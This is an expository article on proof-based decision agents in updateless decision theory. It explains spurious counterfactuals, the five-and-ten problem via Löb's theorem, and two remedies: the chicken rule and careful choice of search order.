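# Third-person counterfactuals and spurious counterfactuals in provability-based decision agents

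## Agents that reason about their own actions by proof

A provability-based decision agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for mathematical proofs of statements of the form "if this program takes action a, then outcome u follows". It takes the action with the best outcome it finds. Since 2010, researchers in decision theory have designed such agents to define exactly what *would* happen if an agent did something that it may not in fact do, an idea that theories of choice rely on heavily. The agents are idealized models, small and precise enough that one can prove that a given way of comparing actions works or fails.

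Proof is an odd way to reason about actions, because the "if" of logic differs from the "if" in "what would happen if". A sentence such as "if the agent takes action a, outcome u follows" can be a theorem merely because the agent provably does not take a. Such a theorem, called a *spurious counterfactual*, gives no information about what would happen if the agent took a. An agent that acts on one can choose badly. An observer judging someone else's agent has a related difficulty, since the observer may know which action the agent took.

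### The agent and the universe

The setting consists of two programs. The *universe* U takes no input and returns an outcome, here a sum of money. The *agent* A takes no input and returns an action, and U calls A at some point. A has the source code of both programs, including its own (a program can contain a description of itself using a standard technique, the quine). A therefore has all the information about the world and only needs to work out what the two programs imply.

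Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory, fits this format easily. In the usual story a very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The small one holds $1,000. The large one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the player would take the large box alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the player would take both. The player then chooses. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote the story as a program in which the predictor simply runs the player. With slightly different variable names, it looks like this:

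```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    small_box = 1000
    large_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0

    action = A()
    if action == 1:
        return large_box
    return small_box + large_box
```

Action 1 takes only the large box, and action 2 takes both. The two calls run the same deterministic program, so they return the same number, and U returns $1,000,000 if that number is 1 and $1,000 if it is 2. This rules out the other two combinations of prediction and action, in which a player would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes after a prediction of one, or nothing by taking one box after a prediction of both. Outcomes are numbered from best to worst, so $1,000,000 is outcome 1 and $1,000 is outcome 2.

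For this program, one can compare the two actions by replacing both calls to A with 1 and running U, then doing the same with 2. This method fails on a variant that Slepnev's collaborator Vladimir Nesov (2010) gave in *Controlling Constant Programs*. There the predictor runs another program, A2, which may look nothing like A but always returns the same number as A. Replacing only the call to A holds the prediction fixed while varying the action, which leads to the conclusion that taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. Nesov argued that U has no parameter for A's choice, so one has to reconstruct how the outcome depends on the action from the code of U and A. Proof search does this without a special procedure for locating the agent. If it is provable that A2 and A agree, a proof about U can use that fact like any other.

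### The trouble with the action not taken

Suppose that A returns 1. What would U have returned if A had returned 2? The output of A is as fixed as the product of 7 and 8, so "A() = 2" is a false mathematical statement. Supposing it is more like supposing that 7 × 8 = 54 than supposing that it rained yesterday. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. According to *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), the difficulty is that a deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, so the question of what would follow from another seems ill-defined, yet the procedure has to answer it in order to choose.

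Classical logic has an "if", the *material conditional*, written →. The sentence P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If A returns 1, then "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" is true, but so are "A() = 2 → U() = 5" and Slepnev's example, which says that if A takes both boxes, Santa Claus appears.

This is a practical problem for an agent, as a commenter showed in the discussion under Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Let U return 1,000 if A returns 1, and 5 if A returns 2. Suppose A relies on a faulty module that rates two sentences as 99 per cent likely: "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and "A() = 2 → U() = 5". A compares 1 with 5 and returns 2, so it gets 5 instead of 1,000. Yet both sentences are true. The second follows from the code of U. The first is true only because A relied on it and returned 2, which made its antecedent false.

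Since true conditionals aren't enough, one can require provable ones, which is stricter. In Newcomb's problem, "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" has a short proof from the code of U. Suppose that A returns 2. Then the prediction is 2, the large box is empty, the player takes both boxes, and the total is 1,000. The proof does not depend on how A works. "A() = 2 → U() = 5" has no comparable proof. Anyone who could prove it could combine it with the first conditional and conclude that A does not return 2, because U cannot return both 1,000 and 5. The nonsensical conditional is therefore provable exactly when "A() ≠ 2" is provable. As long as the agent's proof system cannot prove of any action that the agent doesn't take it, the agent finds only the sensible theorems. Most of the theory of these agents concerns how to guarantee that condition.

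### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

The proof system is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Numbers can encode programs and their runs, so "A() = 1" and "U() = 1,000" are sentences of arithmetic. A proof system is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. A system that proves "A() ≠ 1" when A returns 1 is unsound, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves "A() = 1". Papers on these agents assume that PA is sound, as most mathematicians do.

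Proofs are finite strings of symbols, and numbers can encode these too. That makes it possible to write, inside arithmetic, the sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of X". Logicians abbreviate it as □X, read "PA proves X". PA can then prove things about what PA proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions, which the logician Martin Löb formulated in the 1950s, that govern the box:

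- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, then □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent" and ¬□⊥ means "PA is consistent". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. This matters for agents because it implies that PA, if consistent, cannot prove of any sentence X that X is unprovable. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □X, and hence ¬□X → ¬□⊥. A proof of ¬□X in PA would therefore yield a proof of PA's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

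Löb's theorem goes further. Since PA is sound, the sentence □X → X ("if PA proves X, then X") is true for every X. One might expect PA to prove all these sentences. Löb showed that it proves □X → X only when it already proves X itself:

If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

The same holds inside the system, where PA proves □(□X → X) → □X. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which X is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. In plain words, PA cannot prove that its proofs of X are reliable unless it also proves X.

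Löb's theorem applies directly to programs that act on proofs. Let A return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1", and 2 otherwise. A returns 1, although its definition seems to allow either answer. From the code of A, PA proves □(A() = 1) → A() = 1, so by Löb's theorem it also proves A() = 1, which makes A return 1. Here "A() = 1" in effect asserts its own provability, and Leon Henkin asked about sentences of this kind in 1952. The same mechanism can make a bad choice provable, as in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent takes five dollars when it could take ten.

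### Searching for proofs, and why the agent has an oracle

Slepnev's 2010 agent is a program that an ordinary computer could in principle run. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length, collects every theorem of the form "A() = a → U() = u", and returns the action paired with the largest u. On Newcomb's problem it finds one theorem that pairs action 1 with 1,000,000 and another that pairs action 2 with 1,000, so it returns 1. Slepnev thought the reason for its success "very weird". Most of the theorems the agent compares have false antecedents, but the agent makes the antecedent of the chosen theorem true by acting on it, and so it does receive the million dollars.

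By the following year Slepnev was unhappy with the length limit, an arbitrary constant that U does not determine. Simply removing it fails for two reasons. First, a search for a nonexistent proof never ends, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence has a PA proof. Second, if A is an ordinary program that eventually stops, a PA proof can follow its run step by step to establish what A returns, and therefore also what A does not return. Every nonsensical conditional about the other actions then follows. The limit offers some protection against this, roughly because a full record of A's search is longer than any proof the search examines.

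The 2011 version gives both programs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. A uses it only as a provability oracle, to learn whether PA proves a given sentence X. A asks the oracle about a program that lists PA proofs one after another and stops when it reaches a proof of X. This program stops exactly when PA proves X, so the oracle's answer tells A whether X is a theorem.

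The oracle removes the endless searches, and it can also stop PA from retracing A's run. When the oracle answers "yes", PA can prove that the answer is correct, by Löb's first condition. PA can never prove that a "no" is correct, because it cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. So if A's choice depended on a "no", PA cannot retrace the whole run. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev described the effect as putting determinism just out of the formal system's reach. This blocks the most direct way to prove "A() ≠ a", but other ways remain, and Slepnev's agent has a further safeguard against them.

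No physical computer contains such an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable because the agent serves as a definition of "choosing the best action", not as a practical algorithm. That seems right for the purpose, though it means we can infer little from the idealized agent's success about what a program with limited time could do. Their version is the simplest to state. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, goes through the actions, checking whether PA proves "A() = a → U() = o". It takes the first action for which PA proves this, or a default action if there is none. On Newcomb's problem, with action 1 first in the list, the agent first checks whether PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000". PA does prove it, so the agent takes only the large box.

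The definition works only when an action's outcome is provable. If the outcome depends partly on chance, or if PA is too weak to settle it, the agent may find no proof and take its default action.

### Whose question, and about which agent

The idea of treating a choice as the output of a known program goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that built on Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory". Dai's agent knows its own source code and asks what follows if that code returns one output instead of another. The choice affects every program that calls this code or a logically equivalent piece of code. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. To work out the consequences of a choice, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left its contents open. Between 2010 and 2012, Slepnev and Nesov replaced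 it with formal proof. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, later proved with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that a proof-based agent is optimal in a certain sense. Soares then wrote a post on "global UDT", in which he asked what a given agent *should* have done in a given universe. Fallenstein replied with *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015), on the more modest question of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

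Fallenstein's post distinguishes two pairs of ideas that are easily confused. The first pair is first-person and third-person counterfactuals, which differ in who asks the question. A *first-person counterfactual* is a question an agent has to answer about its own action while deciding. For example, before A returns anything, it looks for a proof of "A() = 2 → U() = u". A *third-person counterfactual* is an outsider's question about an agent's choice, as when a programmer reads in a log that A took only the large box and wonders what A would have received for taking both.

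A deciding agent and a programmer reading its log can ask the same question in the same words, but the agent has the advantage that its proof system may be unable to prove what it will do. The programmer already knows that "A() = 1", from which every conditional beginning "A() = 2 →" follows at once, so the agent's method is useless to the programmer. Slepnev warned in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that his construction explained only an agent's counterfactuals about itself, and that an agent applying it to some other agent would "fail miserably".

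The second pair differs in what we suppose to have changed: in a *logical counterfactual*, the same program returned another action, while in a *physical counterfactual*, somebody put another program in its place. These can give different results. For example, a universe might pay $100 if the agent's source code is exactly that of A, whatever action the agent takes. If A had returned 2 instead of 1, it would still have received $100, but a program that always returns 2 would have received nothing in A's place. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the two counterfactuals happen to agree, because a program that always takes both boxes gets $1,000, which is also what the code of U assigns to A taking both.

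The word "physical" has a second use in this literature. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies it to the counterfactuals of causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, which changes the agent's action and holds fixed everything the action does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, this means keeping the prediction at 1 while the player takes both boxes, for a total of $1,001,000, which U can never return. Both uses contrast with the logical counterfactual, in which the algorithm's output changes wherever the algorithm runs. The first use describes a possible situation, in which the agent is swapped, but the second describes an impossible one, because the prediction comes from running the player's program and must match its output.

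A proof-based agent's search uses first-person, logical counterfactuals. The optimality theorem uses third-person, physical ones, because it compares the agent with other agents that might have stood in its place. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, the group considered both logical and physical counterfactuals on the first morning of Easwaran's visit. They chose the physical kind because it seemed easier to reason about, and a first version of the theorem followed very quickly. Fallenstein nevertheless thought that the logical kind was what one cares about when asking whether an agent chose well. A third-person, logical notion still has to be defined, which would describe what the same agent would have brought about by another action, as judged from outside.

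## How a valid proof can mislead the agent

A definition of counterfactuals for outside observers has to exclude spurious ones. Spurious counterfactuals also mislead agents that are still deciding, and the harm is easier to see in that case. An agent can take five dollars when it could have taken ten, even though its proof system is sound and it relies only on valid proofs.

### The simplest agent and the five-and-ten problem

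The simplest proof-based agent considers its actions one at a time. For each action a, it looks for a proof of "A() = a → U() = u", where u is an amount of money, and keeps the first u for which it finds one. It then takes the action with the highest u. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gave this agent a provability oracle and, for each action, a list that sets the order in which it tries the possible amounts. In outline:

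```
def A():
    kept = {}
    for a in actions:
        for u in amounts[a]:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                kept[a] = u
                break
    return the action a with the highest kept[a]
```

If two actions end up with the same amount, a tie rule picks one of them.

The five-and-ten problem is about as easy as a decision can be. A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill lie on a table, the agent takes one of them, and only the money matters:

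```
def U():
    if A() == five:
        return 5
    return 10
```

There is no predictor and no copy of the agent. PA easily proves "A() = five → U() = 5" and "A() = ten → U() = 10" from the code of U, and an agent that keeps these two theorems takes the ten. But the agent keeps the first theorem it finds about each action, which may be a different one. Suppose its list of possible amounts begins with 5 for taking five and with 0 for taking ten. U never returns 0, but A cannot tell this before it searches, so the list includes 0.

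### The derivation line by line

With these lists, A takes the five. Benson-Tilsen's argument for this has nine lines, each a theorem of PA. In the lines below, "A = five" is short for "A() = five", and stars mark the two lines that depend on the order of the search.

1. A = five → U = 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. □(A = five → U = 5). This follows from line 1 by Löb's first condition.
3. (★) A finds the proof of "A = five → U = 5" and keeps 5 as the amount for taking five.
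4. □(A = five) → □(A = five). This is trivial, and introduces the supposition that PA proves "A = five".
5. □(A = five) → □(A ≠ ten). A returns only one action.
6. □(A = five) → □(A = ten → U = 0). Once PA has refuted "A = ten", it can prove that "A = ten" implies anything.
7. (★) □(A = five) → A finds the proof of "A = ten → U = 0" and keeps 0 as the amount for taking ten.
8. □(A = five) → A = five. By lines 3 and 7, A compares 5 with 0 and returns five.
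9. A = five. This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA is sound, A really does return five.

Lines 4 to 8 only show what would follow if PA proved "A = five". They would not mislead the agent on their own, because nothing up to that point provides such a proof. But line 8 establishes that a proof of "A = five" would make it true. This has the form □X → X, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A = five".

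A asks the oracle whether PA proves "A = five → U = 5" and whether PA proves "A = ten → U = 0", gets "yes" both times, and takes the five. The argument above explains why the oracle answers "yes" to the second question, but A doesn't have to work through it.

PA has proved nothing false. A does return five, and "A = ten → U = 0" is true because A doesn't return ten. PA also proves "A = ten → U = 10". The two conditionals don't contradict each other, because together they are equivalent to "A ≠ ten", which is also true. A goes wrong by treating the first theorem it finds about an action as a prediction of the utility that action would produce. A never takes the ten, so it never observes a result that could correct the prediction. More time to think wouldn't help either, because the spurious theorem would still be provable.

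### Why the order of the search matters

The starred lines go from "there is a proof" to "A finds this proof and acts on it". That step requires knowing the order in which A searches.

PA can prove line 7 only because the code of A puts 0 first on its list of amounts. If PA proves that A doesn't take the ten, it also proves "A = ten → U = 0", "A = ten → U = 5" and "A = ten → U = 10". A keeps only whichever of these amounts comes first on its list. If the list began with 10, A would keep 10 and take the ten.

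Line 3 looks safer because A does take the five, so PA, being sound, proves only one amount for that action. But PA cannot prove this, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would also prove "A = five → U = 0", and an agent with 0 first on its list for five would keep 0. Putting 5 first avoids this problem, because the agent then starts by checking whether PA proves "A = five → U = 5", and PA can verify that it does.

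Without any such condition, the argument would also work with "five" and "ten" exchanged. Suppose PA proves that A takes the ten. Then PA also proves that taking five yields 0, so A compares 10 with 0 and takes the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A = ten". PA would then prove both "A = five" and "A = ten", a contradiction. As Benson-Tilsen points out, the starred steps therefore cannot always be available. For a given agent, at most one of the two arguments works, and the lists determine which. If the list for five begins with 0 and the list for ten begins with 10, the reversed argument works. A then takes the ten, which is the right action, but because of a spurious theorem that taking five yields 0.

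The failure can also occur when the lists are in a natural order. Suppose A tries the amounts from smallest to largest, 0, 5, 10, for both actions. If PA proves "A = five", then A keeps 0 for taking ten, and either 0 or 5 for taking five. If ties go to five, A takes the five in either case, so PA proves □(A = five) → A = five and, by Löb's theorem, A = five. If ties go to ten, the same argument with the actions exchanged shows that A takes the ten. The tie rule alone therefore determines whether A gets five dollars or ten. Benson-Tilsen also proves which action the agent takes for any choice of lists, and concludes that it is dangerous for an agent of this kind to know its own search order.

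The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* disputes this part of the argument. It considers an agent that searches through proofs one after another and stops at the first one that favours an action. That agent might find a proof favouring the ten before it reaches the spurious one, and PA would have to rule that out to prove line 8. The argument works if the agent ignores every proof except a proof of the one spurious sentence, but the post describes this version as no longer interesting, because that agent can only take the five or run forever.

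This objection is fair against informal versions of the argument, which often assume that the agent will find a proof if one exists. It doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen's agent, A. That agent asks an oracle about one sentence at a time, so it can't find a proof of some other sentence first, and the oracle answers "yes" whenever a proof exists. Yet A isn't hard-coded to ask about only one sentence. It asks about every action and will accept any amount on its list. The objection does have force against ordinary programs that list proofs by length.

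### Feeding the agent a proof

Slepnev had described an agent with the same fault two years earlier in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), posted as cousin_it. He credited Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another forum member, orthonormal, had then asked for a formal example.

In Slepnev's example, a separate program Q does the searching. The agent receives a proof from Q and checks it, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. If not, it solves the problem in its own way. With the actions renamed to match the five-and-ten problem, the programs look like this:

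```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == five:
        return 5
    return 10

def A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
       "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise solve the problem by other means
```

The argument must go through Q because a proof P about A(P) would have to contain a statement that includes all of P, which would make P longer than itself. The proof can instead refer to a short program that produces P.

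A seems careful. It accepts only valid proofs, and only proofs that compare the action with all the alternatives. The honest proof is easy to find: taking ten pays 10, and anything else pays at most 10. Q, however, looks for a proof of a different sentence, X:

A(Q()) = five → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ five → U() ≤ 5.

Q searches through all proofs for a proof of X and returns one if it finds it. Suppose that X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, A checks it and takes the five, and U returns 5. That makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. So Q finds a proof of X, and A takes the five.

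Q searches for a specific proof, so it doesn't matter which proof it might otherwise find first. In a comment on the post, Nesov attributed the danger to the combination of a search that accepts only the spurious argument, skipping the natural one, and an agent that acts on whatever Q returns. This combination is enough to make the spurious argument true. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot use just any proof searcher, even one that returns only valid proofs, because valid proofs can lead the agent to take arbitrary actions.

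Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev worried more about searchers that go wrong by accident. Suppose that U performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A natural proof that taking ten is best has to work through this calculation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof in favour of five can ignore that branch of U, so its length barely changes. A searcher that sensibly saves time by starting with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If U returned 0 instead of 10 after the long calculation, the same searcher might correctly choose the five for a spurious reason, and nobody could detect the fault from the agent's behaviour.

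Slepnev's post leaves open whether this can happen to an agent that goes through proofs in order of length. Orthonormal asked whether someone could rewrite U so that a particular spurious proof always comes up first, and Slepnev answered that he did not know. Another commenter, gRR, proposed several versions of U, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments. One gap was that A could find a different proof earlier, which is also the sceptic's objection to Benson-Tilsen's derivation. One version did not answer the question because, as gRR admitted, its U behaved in the same way whatever agent it faced.

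A self-fulfilling proof can exist even when the search has a length limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program called DupocBot(k), which cooperates with its opponent if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the opponent will cooperate. When DupocBot(k) plays against a copy of itself, the sentence it tries to prove is true only if the search succeeds. For every k above a certain size, the search succeeds and both copies cooperate. But an agent that compares actions may stop its search early because it has found something else. As Slepnev remarked to gRR, agents that cooperate in the way DupocBot(k) does look for a proof of only one statement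 and never stop early for that reason.

### Which agents are at risk

Spurious counterfactuals can mislead an agent when it compares actions, because a comparison needs a theorem about at least one action that the agent will not take. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) makes this point with a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed for a different purpose. Under their rule, an agent takes an action only if it has proved that if it takes the action, it achieves some fixed goal, such as "at least 7 dollars". Taking the action makes the "if" part of the theorem true, so the agent does achieve the goal. The agent never relies on a theorem about an action it doesn't take, so spurious counterfactuals cannot mislead it.

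Such an agent is a *satisficer*, meaning it looks for something good enough. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the threshold. The agent may settle for the five if the threshold is 5, whereas a threshold of 7 means it can act only by taking the ten.

Agents that do not strictly maximize may still have this problem. This matters because realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best available. Fallenstein's note describes a plausible design in which the agent takes a fallback action unless it can prove within some time limit that another action yields more. If the fallback is to take the ten, the agent may prove that taking the ten yields 1 and taking the five yields 5. It then takes the five, and because it does not take the ten, the theorem about the ten is vacuously true. Fallenstein noted that Slepnev's construction can easily be adapted to produce such an agent.

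### Whether the agent is just badly written

A natural objection is that none of this reveals anything deep, because no competent programmer would build these agents. Readers raised versions of it in response to *Decision Theory* (2018), part of Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's series *Embedded Agency*, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

The example agent in that series is more open to the objection than Benson-Tilsen's agent. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so pays more than taking the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. One reader saw nothing wrong with the result, since nobody had defined this program to find the best action. Demski replied that the design is still supposed to do well, that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs might write it by accident, and that people had once seriously proposed something like it.

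Slepnev's 2010 agent resembles the simplest agent, except that it keeps the largest amount it can prove for each action instead of the first. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* explained why this matters. If the agent could prove two different amounts for an action that it doesn't take, it could prove that it doesn't take the action. It could then prove any amount for that action, including one larger than the amount for the action it does take, and so it would take the action it was supposed not to take. The agent can therefore prove only one amount for each action, at least if the length limit leaves room for the extra steps. Changing "largest" to "first" would remove this protection, and a programmer who did so to save time probably wouldn't notice.

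Another reader, Konstantin Surkov, asked what the mystery was, given that people take the ten without difficulty. Demski answered that people may well have absurd beliefs about the action they reject. Somebody who knows they will take the ten might think they would have to be blind to take the five. This belief is harmless because it concerns the worse action. A formal agent can have the same kind of absurd belief about the better action. It takes the five, knows that it does, and cannot find out that the ten would be better, because its predictions about taking the ten are absurd. Demski thought it hard for a human to end up in this position, but not so hard for a formal agent that reasons about itself the same way it reasons about the rest of the world.

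An agent could be built to avoid that last condition. Benson-Tilsen notes that when the payoff depends only on the action taken, the agent could consider every possible policy in its place and prove what each would earn, without reasoning about itself. This works in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent loses the ability to recognize other copies of itself by deduction, which Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem requires. The objection is right that the five-and-ten problem alone doesn't require a self-referential agent. But other problems do, and an agent built for them should still be able to take the larger bill in the five-and-ten problem.

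A commenter, Shmi, suggested that an agent can examine its algorithm, see that it takes the ten, and stop, because an agent that knows its own action doesn't need to ask about the others. Nesov asked what the agent should do if it sees that it takes the five. If what it sees can influence its decision, the agent needs a response to that case too, and accepting the result would be the wrong one. The agent could instead do the opposite of what it has proved, which is the idea behind the chicken rule.

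Another common suggestion is to add a little randomness. A commenter called Gurkenglas proposed a version in which the agent leaves each action a minute probability ε and looks for a proof that its payoff is a particular linear function of the actions' probabilities. A false claim that ten pays 0 would then no longer be self-fulfilling, since the agent sometimes takes the ten and receives 10. Garrabrant replied that this is exploration, in which the agent really does try the other action, and not just uncertainty about what it will do. He also gave a harder case, in which the agent has a twin with the same source code who faces the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability of taking the ten. Since the twins always act alike, one can prove that the payoff is 5 + 5p. If one can also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the five, the payoff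 is 5 − 5p. An agent that finds both proofs must resolve the conflict somehow, and if it defaults to five, so does its twin, which completes the Löbian argument. Gurkenglas objected that each twin has its own random bits, so nobody can prove that they always act alike. The example therefore depends on how the twins' randomness is related and on Garrabrant's added assumption that the agent defaults to five.

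A related problem affects agents based on *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences through a market where simple programs trade bets on them. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a trader in such a market can repeat a misleading bet round after round without losing money, and spurious counterfactuals in proof-based systems are another form of the same problem.

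## Two ways to block spurious proofs

The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because PA refutes the better action, meaning that PA proves the agent doesn't take it. A better agent has to prevent PA from refuting any of its actions. It can do this with an explicit instruction called the chicken rule, or by trying the possible amounts in a suitable order.

### The chicken rule

The *chicken rule* is the instruction "if PA proves that you will not take action a, take a at once". Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Nesov had worked out the rule some months before Slepnev published it, in the words "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He later noticed that it gives a much cleaner result when the agent has an oracle. The agent in *A model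 of UDT with a halting oracle* combines the two ideas:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for a in actions:
        look for a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is no such u:
            give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

When this version gives up, Slepnev has the agent "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". By "fair" he meant, roughly, that the outcome depends only on the agent's action. A universe that rewards agents for having a particular source code is unfair, and for any decision theory, one can build an unfair universe that punishes it. A commenter suggested that the agent could count an action as worth 0 when PA proves no amount for it. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he didn't want to call the agent optimal. PA often proves no amount for an action in games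 between players who differ from each other, and he had no good solution for those cases.

### Why the agent takes one box

Slepnev's proof that this agent takes only the large box in Newcomb's problem consists of two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U, whatever the code of A is.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other amount for either action. Suppose PA also proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". U cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove "A() ≠ 1". The first loop would then return action 1, or action 2 if PA had refuted that as well and A checked it first. Either way, PA would have proved that A does not return the action it does return, so PA would not be sound. The same argument works for action 2.

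The first loop therefore returns nothing. The second loop finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so A returns 1. The order in which the second loop tries the amounts doesn't matter, because PA proves only one amount for each action.

The chicken rule also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The earlier derivation relied on the step "if PA proves that A takes the five, then A takes the five". With the chicken rule, if PA proved that A takes the five, it would also prove that A doesn't take the ten, and A would then take the ten. The derivation can therefore no longer establish the step it needs to apply Löb's theorem.

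Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out, for an agent with two actions, that Lemma 2 needs a little less than soundness. If PA proves that A does not take the action it checks first, A takes that action after a single "yes" from the oracle. PA can verify a "yes", so PA also proves that A takes the action, and is therefore inconsistent. If PA proves this only about the action that A checks second, A reaches that action after a "no", which PA cannot verify. PA could then prove something false about A and still be consistent. To exclude this, one has to assume that PA stays consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom.

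A only reacts to proofs in PA, and this argument is not one. It relies on PA being sound, which PA cannot prove, so it belongs to a stronger system, such as standard set theory. PA cannot prove Lemma 2 either. This answers one reader's objection that the argument defeats itself. The reader thought that proving that A returns 1, and therefore does not return 2, would make A return 2.

### A rule that never fires

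The chicken rule makes A take any action that PA proves A will not take. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so A never acts on the rule. PA cannot prove that the rule never fires, however, because it cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. Every action therefore remains consistent with PA's axioms, and a conditional about an action has to come from the code of U or from some other real connection between the action and the outcome.

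A commenter proposed a seemingly gentler rule, under which A skips the actions that PA refutes and takes the best of the others. A reply pointed out that if PA proved that A takes some action, A would skip all the others and take that one, however bad it was. A would in effect be predicting its action instead of evaluating its options. Under the chicken rule, A has to compare all its actions before it takes one.

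### Choosing the search order

Benson-Tilsen studied whether a suitable search order could protect an agent without a chicken rule. He used the agent from the previous section, which keeps, for each action, the first amount on a list that PA proves. He assumed that the outcome depends only on the action taken, and that PA can prove the true amount for each action.

For an action x, let f(x) be the first amount on its list and u(x) the amount that x would really bring. The agent always keeps one of these two, so the rest of the list makes no difference. If PA proves only u(x), the agent keeps u(x). If PA proves any other amount for x, then PA also proves that the agent does not take x. PA can then prove every amount for x, so the agent keeps f(x).

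Benson-Tilsen then compares actions in three ways. One amount "beats" another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and the tie rule favours the first amount's action.

- x is *above* y if u(x) beats u(y).
- x *dominates* y if u(x) and f(x) both beat f(y).
- x is *safe* if x dominates every action above it, and no action below x dominates x.

His theorem states that there is exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it.

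Domination makes a refutation self-fulfilling. Suppose that x dominates y, and that PA refutes y. The agent then keeps f(y) for y. For x it keeps either u(x) or f(x), and both are greater than f(y), so the agent doesn't take y. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if it refutes y, the agent doesn't take y. By Löb's theorem, PA does refute y, and the agent doesn't take it, even if y would have given higher utility.

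The other half of the definition concerns an agent that takes x although y is above it. Since PA is sound, the agent keeps u(x) for x. It can't keep u(y) for y, because u(y) beats u(x) and the agent would then take y. So it keeps f(y), and u(x) beats f(y). Suppose f(x) did not beat f(y). Then a refutation of x would lead the agent to compare f(x) with f(y) and reject x, so by Löb's theorem PA would refute x. This is impossible, because PA is sound and the agent takes x. So f(x) beats f(y), and x dominates y.

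These two arguments show that whatever action the agent takes is safe. No other action can be safe, because the safe action dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

In the five-and-ten problem, u(five) = 5 and u(ten) = 10. Let the list for taking ten begin with 0 and the list for taking five begin with 5, as in the Löbian derivation. Both u(five) and f(five) are 5, which is more than f(ten) = 0, so taking five dominates taking ten. Taking ten is therefore not safe, so the agent takes five.

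If both lists instead begin with 10 and ties go to taking ten, taking five no longer dominates taking ten, because u(five) = 5 does not beat f(ten) = 10. Taking ten is safe, and the agent takes it. We can also see this directly, because if PA refuted taking ten, the agent would keep 10 for that action. No amount on the other list is higher and ties go to ten, so the agent would take the ten and PA would have proved something false.

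This is the chicken rule in another form. Benson-Tilsen makes the connection clearer by starting every list with ∞, which counts as higher than any number. U never returns ∞, so if PA proves "A() = a → U() = ∞", it also proves A() ≠ a, and the agent then takes a. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst, has the same protection without a separate rule.

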